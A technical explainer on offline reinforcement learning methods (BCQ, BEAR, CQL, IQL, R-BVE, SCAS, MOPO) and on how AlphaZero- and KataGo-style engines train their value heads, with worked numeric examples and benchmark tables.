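Hopper has infinitely many possible actions. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested whether the problem also occurs with few actions, using nine Atari games that have at most 18 joystick actions. They partly trained a DQN, the standard neural-network version of Q-learning, and used it to record 10 million new transitions for each game, with some random moves. They then trained three standard algorithms on these records alone.

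All three did poorly. Even the best of them generally scored below the agent that had produced the data, although that agent made some random moves and the offline learners had four times as many training updates. Falls in score coincided with diverging value estimates, and the divergence was sometimes downwards. In most of the games, the estimates of KL-Control, a method designed for fixed datasets, fell without limit and its scores fell too, but it did well in the two games where its estimates remained stable.

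The benchmark seems to conflict with a result by Agarwal and colleagues, also from 2019, in which standard algorithms performed about as well offline as an agent that could act. Their dataset was the entire training history of a DQN, with 50 million transitions from many successive policies, while the benchmark used 10 million from one policy. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues concluded that standard algorithms depend on such large and varied datasets. Variety alone may not be enough, though, because the offline agent in the Hopper experiments failed on the final buffer, which was also a complete training history. That history was one-fiftieth the size and came from a task with continuous actions, so the two results don't establish how much variety a dataset needs.

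## Methods that avoid or penalise unseen actions

An offline method can exclude an unchecked estimate, such as the 3 for quitting in the chain, from the maximum. It can also lower the estimate or use a target that doesn't take a maximum over actions.

### Batch-constrained Q-learning

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed a direct remedy together with their diagnosis. Their tabular rule is ordinary Q-learning with one restriction:

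Q(s,a) ← (1 − η) · Q(s,a) + η · [r + γ · max Q(s′,a′)]

where the maximum runs only over actions a′ that the dataset records in s′. In the chain, going forward is the only recorded action at s3, so the target for s2 is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the target for s1 is 0.81. Both are correct.

This rule can find a better route than any single episode in the data. Suppose one episode starts in state u, moves to a junction m, turns left and earns nothing. Another starts in state v, moves to m, turns right and earns 1. The rule assigns m a value of 1, because turning right is a recorded action there, and therefore assigns moving from u to m a value of 0.9. The resulting policy combines the first half of one episode with the second half of the other, which researchers call "stitching".

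Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in a deterministic problem the rule converges to the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. From any recorded state, this policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data. The proof requires records that don't break off partway, such as complete episodes, but they needn't cover the whole environment. It doesn't extend to stochastic problems, where one lucky transition can make a bad action look good.

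With continuous actions, a dataset almost never contains the exact action under consideration, so the deep version, BCQ, looks for similar ones. It computes the target in four steps:

1. A generative model that imitates the recorded actions proposes n actions for s′.
2. A second network shifts each proposal by at most Φ, towards a higher Q-value.
3. Two Q-networks evaluate each shifted action. BCQ combines their estimates as λ times the smaller plus (1 − λ) times the larger, giving more weight to the smaller.
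4. The target for both networks is r plus γ times the highest combined value.

For example, suppose the networks estimate the value of one action as 4 and 1, and of another as 2.5 and 2.3. A plain average would favour the first action, by 2.5 to 2.4. With λ = 0.75, the combined values are 1.75 and 2.35, so the second action ranks higher. The weighting penalises disagreement, which is usually greater where data are scarce, but it does not help if both networks make the same mistake.

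With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ imitates the data, and as n and Φ grow it approaches ordinary Q-learning. Fujimoto and colleagues tested it in the three settings where DDPG had failed, and in a fourth where the data were 100,000 steps from an expert that acted randomly 30% of the time and noisily otherwise. BCQ was the only algorithm that matched or beat the policy that collected the data in every setting, and its value estimates remained stable. On pure expert data, plain imitation did slightly better.

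### BEAR: the same actions, but not the same frequencies

BCQ's generative model mostly proposes common actions, which is a drawback if those actions are bad. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) argue in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* that a learned policy should stay within the support of the data, meaning the actions that the data-collecting policy chose with more than some small probability. The learned policy doesn't have to copy how often those actions were chosen. If the data-collecting policy picked each of ten actions 10% of the time, the learned policy could always take the best of the ten, whereas copying the frequencies would make it act at random.

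They prove a bound that shows what is at stake in the choice of Π, the set of policies an algorithm may use:

average shortfall ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² · [C(Π) · δ + ((1 − γ)/γ) · b(Π)]

The shortfall is the gap between the learned policy's value and the best possible value, and δ is the average error that each round of updates introduces. C(Π) measures how far the allowed policies can depart from the data, and b(Π) measures what is lost if the best policy isn't among them. A larger set of allowed policies raises C(Π) and lowers b(Π).

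The BEAR algorithm enforces the constraint approximately by comparing a few actions from the policy with a few from the data. Small samples work well here because they show roughly which actions occur but little about how often. With a million steps of data from a partly trained policy, BEAR consistently beat BCQ, which often did no better than imitation.

The results on random data also support the diagnosis of extrapolation error. Random behaviour makes every action equally likely, so no action is unfamiliar. An off-policy algorithm without a constraint often did well on this data, while BCQ did poorly because its constraint was too strict.

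### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put no constraint on the policy and changed the value estimates instead. Their method, CQL, adds a penalty to the usual squared error. For a bootstrapped target y, it minimises

α · (E_μ[Q(s,a)] − E_D[Q(s,a)]) + ½ · E_D[(Q(s,a) − y)²]

E_D is an average over the recorded states and actions. E_μ is an average over the same states, but with actions drawn from a distribution μ that favours actions with high current Q-values. The E_μ term therefore pushes down the estimates of highly valued actions, and the E_D term pushes up those of recorded actions. If an action is both highly valued and common in the data, the two effects roughly cancel. The weight α sets the strength of the penalty.

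In the most common version, μ is proportional to exp(Q). At s3 in the chain, the estimates are 1 for going forward and 3 for quitting, so μ gives quitting a probability of e³/(e + e³) = 0.88. In the data that probability is 0. With α = 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, one update changes the estimates as follows:

- **Quitting:** 3 − 0.5 × (0.88 − 0) = 2.56
- **Going forward:** 1 − 0.5 × (0.12 − 1) = 1.44

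The squared error has no effect on this first update, because the estimate for going forward equals its target of 1. From the second update on, it pulls that estimate back down. After four updates, the estimate is 1.58 for quitting and 1.59 for going forward, so a greedy policy now goes forward.

The estimate for going forward is then too high, so CQL clearly doesn't make every estimate a lower bound. To see what it does guarantee, let f(a|s) be the share of the records in state s that contain action a. In a table, with μ held fixed, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

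Q(s,a) = y − α · (μ(a|s)/f(a|s) − 1)

Suppose a fifth of the recorded agents at s3 quit, and CQL evaluates a policy that quits half the time, with μ equal to that policy and α = 0.2. CQL underestimates the value of quitting, at 0 − 0.2 × (0.5/0.2 − 1) = −0.3, and overestimates the value of going forward, at 1 − 0.2 × (0.5/0.8 − 1) = 1.075. The average of these estimates under the policy is 0.39, below the policy's true value of 0.5.

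Kumar and colleagues prove that if μ equals the policy and α is large enough to outweigh sampling error, then with high probability the policy's average estimated value in each recorded state is no higher than its true value. Without the term that raises the estimated values of recorded actions, the bound holds for every action separately, but the estimates are lower than they need to be. If the policy changes during training, it must also change slowly for the guarantee to hold.

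The derivation assumes that the data include every action in every recorded state, so it does not hold for unseen actions. In the chain, the estimate for quitting would keep falling, though more and more slowly. The bound also covers only recorded states, and Kumar and colleagues left a rigorous analysis of deep networks for future work.

The estimates did turn out low in practice. The table gives the predicted value minus the actual value on three Hopper datasets. The ensemble method trains 20 Q-networks and uses their lowest estimate.

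| Dataset | CQL | CQL without the upward term | Lowest of 20 networks | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | +24,050 | +66 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | +2,470 | +1,399 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | +885,000 | +4 |

The ensemble's errors show how little protection comes from taking the lowest of several estimates when nothing else restrains them.

### Learning only from recorded actions

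The SARSA target, r + γQ(s′,a′), avoids the problem if a′ is the action the agent took next in the data. In the chain, this gives the correct values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. But it estimates the value of the policy that collected the data, not that of the best policy. At the junction m, where the recorded agents turned left and right equally often, it gives 0.5 instead of 1.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, introduced, moves this average towards the maximum. It fits V(s) to the Q-values of the recorded actions by minimising a lopsided squared error:

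weight · (Q(s,a) − V(s))²

The weight is τ if Q(s,a) is above V(s), and 1 − τ if it is below. The resulting V(s) is called an expectile. At m, where the recorded actions are worth 0 and 1 equally often, V(m) equals τ. As τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best recorded action, which is the maximum that the tabular batch-constrained rule uses.

The algorithm then trains Q(s,a) towards r + γV(s′) with an ordinary squared error. In stochastic problems, an expectile taken directly over these targets would reward lucky transitions, so IQL first averages over the possible next states and applies the expectile only across actions. Finally, it learns a policy by imitating the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with Q(s,a) above V(s), so that no step of training evaluates an unseen action.

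A simpler approach is to learn the SARSA values and improve the policy only once. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues did this for robot control in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), using a constraint to keep the improved policy near the data. They argue that repeated improvement does harm because each round exploits errors in the value estimates and passes the resulting bias to the next.

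Regularized behavior value estimation (R-BVE), which Gulcehre and colleagues developed for problems with a limited set of actions, makes its single policy improvement only at deployment, when the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. In the chain, if the agent's estimate for quitting at s3 were 3, the error would no longer spread to other states, so training would give the right values for going forward. The agent would still quit at s3 when deployed.

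R-BVE therefore adds a ranking penalty during training. For a recorded action a and each alternative b, the penalty is

max(Q(s,b) − Q(s,a) + ν, 0)²

With a margin ν of 0.05, the estimates of 3 and 1 give a penalty of 2.05² ≈ 4.2. The penalty would be zero if the estimate for quitting were below 0.95. Episodes with higher returns get more weight, because otherwise the penalty would favour common actions whether or not they were good.

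### Benchmark results

Most of the early comparisons used D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets for simulated robots, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. In 2020, CQL's advantage was largest on mixtures of random and expert data. It scored 91.1 on such a mixture for a walking robot, and none of the five other methods exceeded 2.7. On five Atari games, it beat two standard algorithms in every game when all three algorithms had 1% of a DQN's training history, but in only three games when they had 10%. This fits the view that pessimism helps most when data are scarce.

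Kostrikov and colleagues compared several methods a year later. The averages below are for nine locomotion datasets and six AntMaze datasets, in which a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze. TD3+BC adds an imitation term to a standard actor-critic algorithm.

| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 51.9 | 16.7 |
| One-step improvement | 76.1 | 20.9 |
| TD3+BC | 75.3 | 27.3 |
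| CQL | 77.6 | 50.6 |
| IQL | 76.9 | 63.0 |

The four offline methods score almost the same on the locomotion tasks. Many of those datasets contain near-optimal episodes, so the methods have little need to stitch together parts of different episodes. The datasets for the larger mazes contain few or no such episodes, and in the two largest, one-step improvement scored 0 while IQL scored 39.6 and 47.5. A toy maze with a dataset of one optimal route and 99 random walks shows why. Under the data-collecting policy, the values along the optimal route dropped to almost nothing a short distance from the goal. IQL with τ = 0.95 recovered nearly the optimal values.

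Brandfonbrener and colleagues reported that one-step improvement beat repeated improvement on most of their tasks. Kostrikov and colleagues argued that part of this comparison was unfair, because the older methods' scores came from an earlier version of the tasks that generally gives lower scores. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues also ran both approaches with their own code. On medium-quality Hopper data, one-step improvement scored 83.3 and repeated improvement scored 54.2. On random data for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, repeated improvement scored higher, with 16.3 against 6.9. Random data cover many actions, which makes repeated evaluation safer and leaves more room for improvement.

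Gulcehre and colleagues found a similar dependence on coverage in Atari. SARSA-style value learning without the ranking penalty did about as well as a standard form of Q-learning on the full datasets, but on small subsets it did considerably better and overestimated values much less. R-BVE, which adds the penalty, had a higher median score than both BCQ and CQL.

These results are five or six years old and don't show which method leads today. Recent work still builds on the same ideas, though that doesn't show that they score well on current benchmarks. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes IQL with two alternative ways of extracting a policy. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes keeping the policy near the data and lowering unsupported estimates as the common strategies. The latter paper keeps the value learning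 of existing algorithms and studies only how to improve the policy using the learned values.

### The cost of pessimism

Pessimism can do more harm when a good action is rare in the data than when it is absent. An offline learner usually has no grounds for choosing an action that never appears, but the data do contain evidence for a rare one, and pessimism may lead the learner to reject it anyway.

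Suppose a rare action makes up 1% of the records in a state and is worth 2, while the common action is worth 1. If a policy takes the rare action half the time, CQL lowers that action's estimated value by α × (0.5/0.01 − 1) = 49α. With α = 0.1, the estimate drops to −2.9 and the policy goes back to the common action. With α = 0.01, it drops only to 1.51, and the rare action still has the higher estimate.

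This penalty depends on the action's share of the data, not on the number of records. An action that makes up 1% of the data gets the same penalty whether it appears in ten records or ten thousand, although ten thousand would be enough to estimate its value quite precisely. In the theory, the amount of data affects the penalty only through α, which can be smaller when the dataset is larger.

The other methods also give little weight to rare actions. If BCQ's generative model reproduces the frequencies in the data, an action that appears 1% of the time will be among ten proposals less than 10% of the time. In IQL, if one recorded action in a hundred is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, τ = 0.9 gives the state a value of only 0.08, and even τ = 0.99 gives 0.5. Raising τ also makes training harder. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a high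 τ reduced IQL's total return by 16.2%.

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CQL performed worse on two simulated robots as random data replaced expert data in its training set. The paper attributes such losses to excessive conservatism, but some of the decline could come from having fewer expert examples.

The right amount of pessimism is difficult to choose without trying the policy out. Kostrikov and colleagues used τ = 0.9 for the mazes and 0.7 for locomotion, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues tuned each algorithm over six settings with access to the simulator. A hospital with only its past records can't run such tests. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest tuning in a simulated version of the task. They did something similar, setting the strength of their ranking penalty on nine Atari games and keeping it fixed for the others.

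## Why unseen states are a different problem from unseen actions

The methods in the previous section deal with unseen actions in states that the dataset contains. They may give no protection in a state missing from the dataset, because training never evaluates the Q-function there.

### Which states the update rule uses

Each Q-learning update evaluates the Q-function in only two states, s and s′, and both come from a record in the dataset. Only the action a′ in the target can be unseen. *Offline Learning for Planning* (Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel, 2020) points out that offline Q-learning computes Q-values only for states in its dataset.

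Suppose the chain from the earlier example has a fourth state, x, that no logged episode enters. Walking from x to s2 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and jumping is worth 0, but the network estimates 0.2 for walking and 5 for jumping. A batch-constrained learner still finds the correct values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for the logged states, because no target contains an estimate for x. The error does harm only if something pushes the agent into x after training, because a greedy agent will then jump.

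Restricting the agent to recorded actions doesn't help in a state x that is missing from the training data, because x has no recorded actions. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore defines the set of supported actions in such a state as empty. CQL applies its penalty only in recorded states. Training in those states also changes the network's output at x, since all states share the same weights, but there is no training target at x to compare that output with.

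### How agents reach unseen states

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways an agent can leave the states in its dataset. The policy may take an unseen action because its constraint is imperfect, chance may produce a new starting state or transition, or an outside disturbance such as wind may move the agent. Once the agent is in an unseen state, it follows a policy that was not trained for that state, so it may drift further from the data.

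In a deterministic environment with a familiar starting state and complete episodes, a policy that used only recorded actions would never leave the recorded states, so suppressing unseen actions would solve both problems. In practice, the suppression is only approximate. Mao and colleagues ran policies trained with CQL and TD3+BC on a HalfCheetah dataset, and both tended to enter states outside it. A value function trained with full access to the simulator gave these states extremely low values. The evidence is a two-dimensional picture of one dataset, so it shows that drift occurs but not how common it is.

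The environment can also change. Abolfazli, Palmer and Kudenko (2022), in *Data Valuation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested offline methods on simulated robots whose friction and torso mass differed from those in the training data, and the methods performed poorly. Unseen states may explain only part of this, because the same action in the same state also had different consequences.

### Testing the policy in the states it meets

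Researchers usually blame the value function when offline learning does badly. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) compared this explanation with two others: the policy might make poor use of the value function, or it might act badly in the states it meets at test time.

To examine the first alternative, they trained value functions and policies separately, with different amounts of data for each, in more than 15,000 runs across eight environments. The method for deriving a policy from the values often mattered more than the method for learning them. In 15 of 16 settings, directly maximising Q while staying close to recorded actions did at least as well as value-weighted imitation, which IQL normally uses.

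For the second alternative, they measured the squared distance between the policy's action and an expert's action in three sets of states:

- **Training error:** states from the training data.
- **Validation error:** held-out states from the same dataset.
- **Evaluation error:** states that the policy itself visits when it runs.

Park and colleagues trained IQL agents offline on six tasks and then let them continue learning by interaction. In many of the tasks, only the evaluation error fell, while the other two errors stayed flat. The evaluation error also predicted performance best. They concluded that offline methods may already do about as well as they can in states the data covers, and that performance often depends on how the policy generalises to the states it reaches.

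A smaller experiment shows how this problem can go undetected in held-out data. The researchers re-expressed a maze robot's coordinates with an invertible formula, so the network received the same information in a different form. An imitation policy's training and validation errors hardly changed, but its evaluation error fell and it performed much better.

These errors concern the policy's actions, so they don't establish that the value function was wrong in new states. In fact, one of the remedies that Park and colleagues propose relies on the value function there. At each test state, it shifts the policy's action slightly in the direction that raises Q:

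a ← a + β · ∇Q(s,a)

where ∇Q is the slope of the Q-function with respect to the action and β sets the size of the shift. The Q-function stays frozen, yet this improved performance on many of eight tasks, which suggests that the Q-function often still ranked nearby actions usefully. Wider coverage also helped. When the researchers added noise to the expert that collected the data, its actions got worse but it visited more states, and policies trained on the data generally improved.

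Other work has found errors of generalisation in the value function itself. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Kang, Kim and Oh, 2026) maps the values that a standard network assigned to positions in a maze. The network gave high values to positions close to the goal in a straight line, even when a wall made the route long. A network designed to represent travel distances reduced this error with the same training objective, so a wrong value can depend on the network's design as well as on the training data.

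### Steering back and penalising uncertainty

Some methods train the policy to return to familiar states. SCAS, the method that Mao and colleagues propose, takes a recorded transition from s to s′ and adds random noise to s, which gives a new state ŝ. A learned model M predicts where the policy's action would lead from ŝ, and training reduces the penalty

exp(α · (V(s′) − V(s))) · ‖M(ŝ, π(ŝ)) − s′‖²

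The first factor gives more weight to transitions that lead to better states. With α = 5, the weight is 2.7 for a transition that raises the value by 0.2 and 0.37 for one that lowers it by 0.2. The second factor is the squared distance between the predicted state and the recorded one.

Two older methods, SDC and OSR, also steer the agent back toward states in the training data, but they add CQL's penalty to control unseen actions. When Mao and colleagues removed that penalty, both methods' value estimates diverged early in training. CQL by itself let the policy drift into unseen states, so handling one problem doesn't necessarily handle the other. SCAS kept its estimates close to the actual returns without a separate penalty. It also lost less performance than CQL, TD3+BC or SDC when the researchers disturbed the agents' actions at test time.

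SCAS changes what the agent does in unseen states, but it doesn't check the values there. *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) proposes lowering those values directly and reports better performance than methods that consider only unseen actions. A low value can keep an agent away from an unseen state, but it may be no more accurate than a high one.

Model-based methods do evaluate states outside the dataset. MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, learn a model of the environment from the data and use it to generate new transitions for training. As Angelotti and colleagues describe it, MOPO lowers the reward where the model may be wrong:

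r(s,a) − (γ/(1 − γ)) · V_max · D(s,a)

D is the distance between the true and the modelled probabilities of the next state, and V_max is the highest value any next state can have. With γ = 0.9, V_max = 1 and D = 0.05, the penalty is 9 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.45. A policy's return under these reduced rewards is a lower bound on its return in the real environment. The true probabilities are unknown, so a practical algorithm has to estimate D. MOReL similarly builds a pessimistic model that encourages the policy to stay in regions the data-collecting process would probably have visited.

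In Mao and colleagues' comparison, MOPO scored highest by a wide margin on three of the four HalfCheetah datasets but scored zero on all six AntMaze datasets.

Even a very pessimistic value function can generalise. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, studied a robot arm that trained with its shoulder in four positions around a circle and then had to work from any position. They prove, for very wide networks under idealised conditions, that an extremely pessimistic value function can still generalise perfectly if it treats rotated copies of a state alike. A mildly pessimistic function that treats them differently can do worse. Uneven coverage can cause such differences by making the learner more pessimistic about some copies than others.

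### Value errors in covered states

Missing states don't explain every value error. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated up to a billion transitions for each of four long robot tasks and removed test goals that might have required generalisation beyond the data. All four standard methods they tested still failed completely on the hardest task, which involved moving cubes. This limits the earlier conclusion that offline methods do about as well as they can in states the data covers.

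They used a toy task to trace part of the failure to bootstrapping. In the task, an agent must choose the right action in hundreds or thousands of successive states, and the dataset covered all the states evenly. One network learned from one-step targets and another from targets that included 64 rewards before using an estimate. Their training errors were similar, but the one-step network's values were much further from the true ones, especially in states far from the end.

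Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, derive the reason for a deterministic chain without discounting. The error in a state's value is exactly the sum of the one-step errors along the rest of the path:

Q(t) − true value = e(t) + e(t+1) + … + e(H − 1)

where e(t) is the difference between the estimate at step t and its one-step target, and H is the length of the chain. If all the errors are 0.01 over 1,000 steps, the first state's value is wrong by 10. If their signs are random and independent, the error is typically about 0.3. A low training loss can therefore hide a large value error even with full coverage.

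Longer targets reduce this accumulation, but they also include the effects of any bad actions in the recorded episodes. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that learning from fixed-length segments can make optimal and suboptimal policies indistinguishable, no matter how much data there is.

### Unseen moves and unseen positions in board games

In Go, the rules determine exactly which position follows each move. If V(s) is the winning chance of the player to move, and move a leads from s to s′, then

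Q(s,a) = 1 − V(s′)

because it is the opponent's turn in s′. Suppose the opponent's true winning chance in s′ is 0.7 but the value head estimates 0.01. The move then appears to win 99% of the time, when its true value is 30%. The error in the value of the move is the error in the value of the position, with the sign reversed.

Unseen moves and unseen positions are therefore the same gap in the data. A game starts from a familiar position, so it can reach its first unfamiliar one only through a move that the training games never included at that point. A new move causes no difficulty if it leads to a position that the data cover, as when two orders of play produce the same board. Wind or worn joints can put a robot in an unseen state, but in Go the only outside influence is the opponent, who chooses half the moves.

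Tree search makes this gap matter more often. The offline agent in the chain is affected by its error at x only if it reaches x. A game engine applies its value head to positions it is considering, so an error can change its choice of move even if the game never reaches the misjudged position. From a position with 200 legal moves, each allowing 199 replies, there are 39,800 possible positions two moves ahead, and the game passes through only one. The search examines a small selection of them, and most of those it examines never occur in any game. Most of these positions still resemble the training games closely enough for the value head to judge them well.

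Some offline remedies have a counterpart in the basic AlphaZero design and others don't:

| Offline remedy | Counterpart in the engine |
|---|---|
| Prefer recorded actions | Partial: the policy head directs the search towards moves that self-play favoured, but the opponent can play others |
| Lower estimates where data are thin | None: training fits the value head only to game results |
| Penalise an uncertain model | None needed: the rules give the next position exactly, so D is zero |
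| Steer back to familiar states | None: the opponent can keep steering away |
| Improve the policy at test time | Tree search, which relies on the same value head |
| Collect data with wider coverage | More self-play, if it reaches the missing positions |

The third row shows why MOPO's penalty would not help an engine. The penalty measures uncertainty about what happens next, whereas an engine's only uncertainty is about who will win from the resulting position. SCAS would also need changes, because Mao and colleagues designed it for continuous control and note that discrete settings would need a different way of altering states. Adding a little noise to a robot's joint angles gives a similar state, but moving one stone in Go can decide whether a large group lives.

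Pessimism is also harder to apply in a zero-sum game, because lowering one player's estimated winning chance raises the other's. An engine could lower its estimate of its own chances in every unfamiliar position, whichever side is to move, but its search would then model the opponent as aiming for those positions. This would be reasonable against an adversary looking for the engine's mistakes, but against other opponents it could make the engine reject good moves because they lead to unusual positions.

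## How AlphaZero-style engines train their value heads

A value head learns only from positions in the engine's self-play games, and each game provides just one result to learn from. Both limits affect how accurately it evaluates unusual positions.

### One training cycle

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero's training as a repeating cycle:

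1. In position s, the engine runs a tree search of 800 visits. The share of visits that each move receives gives the search probabilities π.
2. The engine picks a move at random according to π, plays it, and searches again for the other side.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. The engine stores every position of the game as a triple (s, π, z), with the sign of z set for the player to move.
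5. Training draws stored positions at random and adjusts the network, which then plays the next games.

For each position, the network outputs a value v and move probabilities p. The loss is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the moves a, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The value runs from −1 to 1, so a 99% chance of winning corresponds to v = 0.98. If that player then loses, the first term is (−1 − 0.98)² = 3.92. Over many games, the average result minimises this term, so a position that the player to move wins 80% of the time should get v = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The second term is smallest when p equals π.

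KataGo's value term is instead 1.5 times the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual result (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). If the network gives the eventual loser a 99% chance of winning, the term is 1.5 × 4.6 = 6.9, compared with 1.0 for an estimate of 50%. Training therefore penalizes confident errors heavily, but only if the position occurs in training and the recorded result contradicts the estimate.

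### What adds variety to the positions

Without some randomness, a given network would play nearly the same game every time. One source of variety is noise in the move probabilities at the root of the search, the position where the engine has to move. AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe, uses

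P(a) = 0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · noise(a)

The noise usually favours a few random moves. If the policy head gives a move a probability of 0.001 and the noise gives it 0.4, the search starts with a probability of about 0.1 for that move. The search will then probably examine the move but can still reject it.

In informal tests, Wu noticed that a good move suggested by the noise might get a poor first evaluation and no further visits. KataGo therefore gives at least √(2 · P · N) visits to each move the search has tried, where N is the total number of visits so far. For P = 0.1 and N = 600, this is about 11. Before choosing which move to play, KataGo subtracts most of a move's extra visits unless that move turned out to be good. The noise therefore affects which positions the search examines more than it affects which positions the games reach.

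Random move selection varies the training games. For the first 30 moves, AlphaGo Zero picks each move at random with probability proportional to its visits, and after that it always plays the most visited move. KataGo raises the visit shares to the power 1/T and picks moves in proportion to the results, with T falling from 0.8 towards 0.2 during the game. If two moves have 80% and 20% of the visits, KataGo plays the second one 15% of the time at T = 0.8 but only 0.1% of the time at T = 0.2.

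KataGo also varies how games begin. On a full-size board, the policy head alone chooses about the first 14 moves on average. In 5% of games, KataGo considers 3 to 10 random moves at an early point, plays the one its network rates highest, and makes the game fair by adjusting the points White gets for moving second. Another 5% are handicap games, and board sizes range from 9×9 to 19×19. Wu mainly wanted to train KataGo on positions that strong self-play would never produce, so that it could analyse amateur games.

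Random deviations are unlikely to produce a shape that takes many coordinated moves. Suppose a shape requires ten moves, each of which the engine would play 5% of the time. If the choices were independent, the engine would play the whole sequence about once in 10 trillion tries, whereas AlphaZero's Go training used 21 million games. An opponent trying to build the shape can choose its share of those moves every time.

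### What narrows the positions

AlphaZero uses the latest version of a single network for both players, so any misjudgment affects both sides. Suppose the network wrongly rates a group of stones as safe. The engine neither defends the group as its owner nor attacks it as the opponent, because its search finds nothing to gain. The group survives, and the game's result appears to confirm the estimate.

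In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) reduced this dependence in one stage of the original AlphaGo's training by having its policy play against randomly chosen earlier versions, to avoid overfitting to the current one. They also found that AlphaGo played better when a network that imitated human moves guided its search than when the stronger self-trained policy did. They suggested this might be because humans choose among a diverse range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

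Old positions also drop out of the training data. AlphaGo Zero trained on positions from its most recent 500,000 games, about a tenth of the 4.9 million it played in its three-day run. By the end of its main run, KataGo was training on roughly the most recent 22 million of its 241 million samples. Odd positions that were common in the early, nearly random games may therefore be absent later. The network may retain some of what it learned about them, but the training loss no longer measures its accuracy on them.

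KataGo also records fewer positions once a game looks decided. If its search has put the losing side's chance of winning, p, below 5% for five turns in a row, it keeps a position with probability 0.1 + 0.9 · (p/0.05), which is 28% at p = 1%. This saves effort on games that really are over, but it also leaves fewer positions where KataGo's estimate is very confident and wrong, like those where it put its chance of winning at 99% before losing to an adversary.

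### Many positions but few results

Each stored position has its own search probabilities, but all positions from one game share the same result, apart from the sign. Wu describes the value target as "highly data-limited" for this reason. AlphaZero's Go training used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion samples, from only 21 million games, so it used each game's result about 137 times on average.

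The shortage of independent results is worse for rare positions. Suppose an unusual shape appears in ten games and stays on the board for 50 moves in each. The dataset then has 500 positions with that shape, but only ten independent results. If the true chance of winning is 50%, ten results estimate it with a standard error of 16 percentage points, whereas 500 independent results would give 2.2.

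Silver, Huang and colleagues first trained AlphaGo's value network on complete games between human players. Successive positions differed by one stone and had the same target, and the network memorised the results instead of learning to judge new positions. They then generated a new dataset. In each game, a network that imitated humans played up to a randomly chosen point, the next move was completely random, and a policy trained by self-play played both sides from there. Only the position after the random move went into the dataset.

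| Training data | Positions | Games | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 29.4 million | 160,000 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| New self-play games | 30 million | 30 million | 0.226 | 0.234 |

The gap between training and test mean squared error shrank from 0.18 to 0.008, which indicates that memorisation had almost disappeared. The two test errors are harder to compare because the test positions also changed from human games to self-play. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show exactly how much of the improvement came from using one position per game.

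This solution requires a whole game for every training position, and AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero went back to storing all positions. The AlphaGo Zero team also trained a network on human games for comparison. They avoided overfitting in that network by having it predict both moves and values and by multiplying the value error by 0.01. In self-play, they weighted the move and value errors equally, but new games kept replacing old ones in the training data.

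Memorisation can still occur if there are too few games. In an informal test with 600 visits for every move, Wu saw "major overfitting due to lack of data" until he doubled the size of the training window. KataGo's main run instead started with 600 visits on a random quarter of moves and 100 on the rest, and stored only positions from the longer searches. This averaged 225 visits per move, so the same amount of search produced about 2.7 times as many games. In shorter runs, reaching a given strength without this technique took 1.37 times as much training.

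### More detailed labels from the same game

KataGo also extracts more information from each finished game. Besides the winner, its network predicts the winning margin and which player will own each point on the board at the end. Wu calls such additional predictions auxiliary targets. A game on a 19×19 board provides 361 ownership labels, though they are far from independent because connected stones live or die together.

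Wu explains the benefit with a game that one player lost by misjudging a single region. If the network is trained only on the result, nothing in that result indicates which part of the board was responsible, whereas the ownership error is large in the misjudged region. Without the ownership and score targets, KataGo needed 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. This comparison measured strength in ordinary games, not the accuracy of values in unusual positions. If a supposedly safe group died in a training game, the ownership labels would make the error clear, but they can't help if such a game never occurs.

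KataGo is also trained to predict the opponent's reply, with the search probabilities on the following turn as the auxiliary target. Removing this target increased the required training by a factor of 1.30. The predicted reply serves only to speed up training, but the search also uses the predicted score, according to Wu's paper. It maximises the expected result plus a smaller bonus for winning by more points. Wang and colleagues describe KataGo's auxiliary outputs as serving only to speed up training, which is therefore inaccurate for the predicted score.

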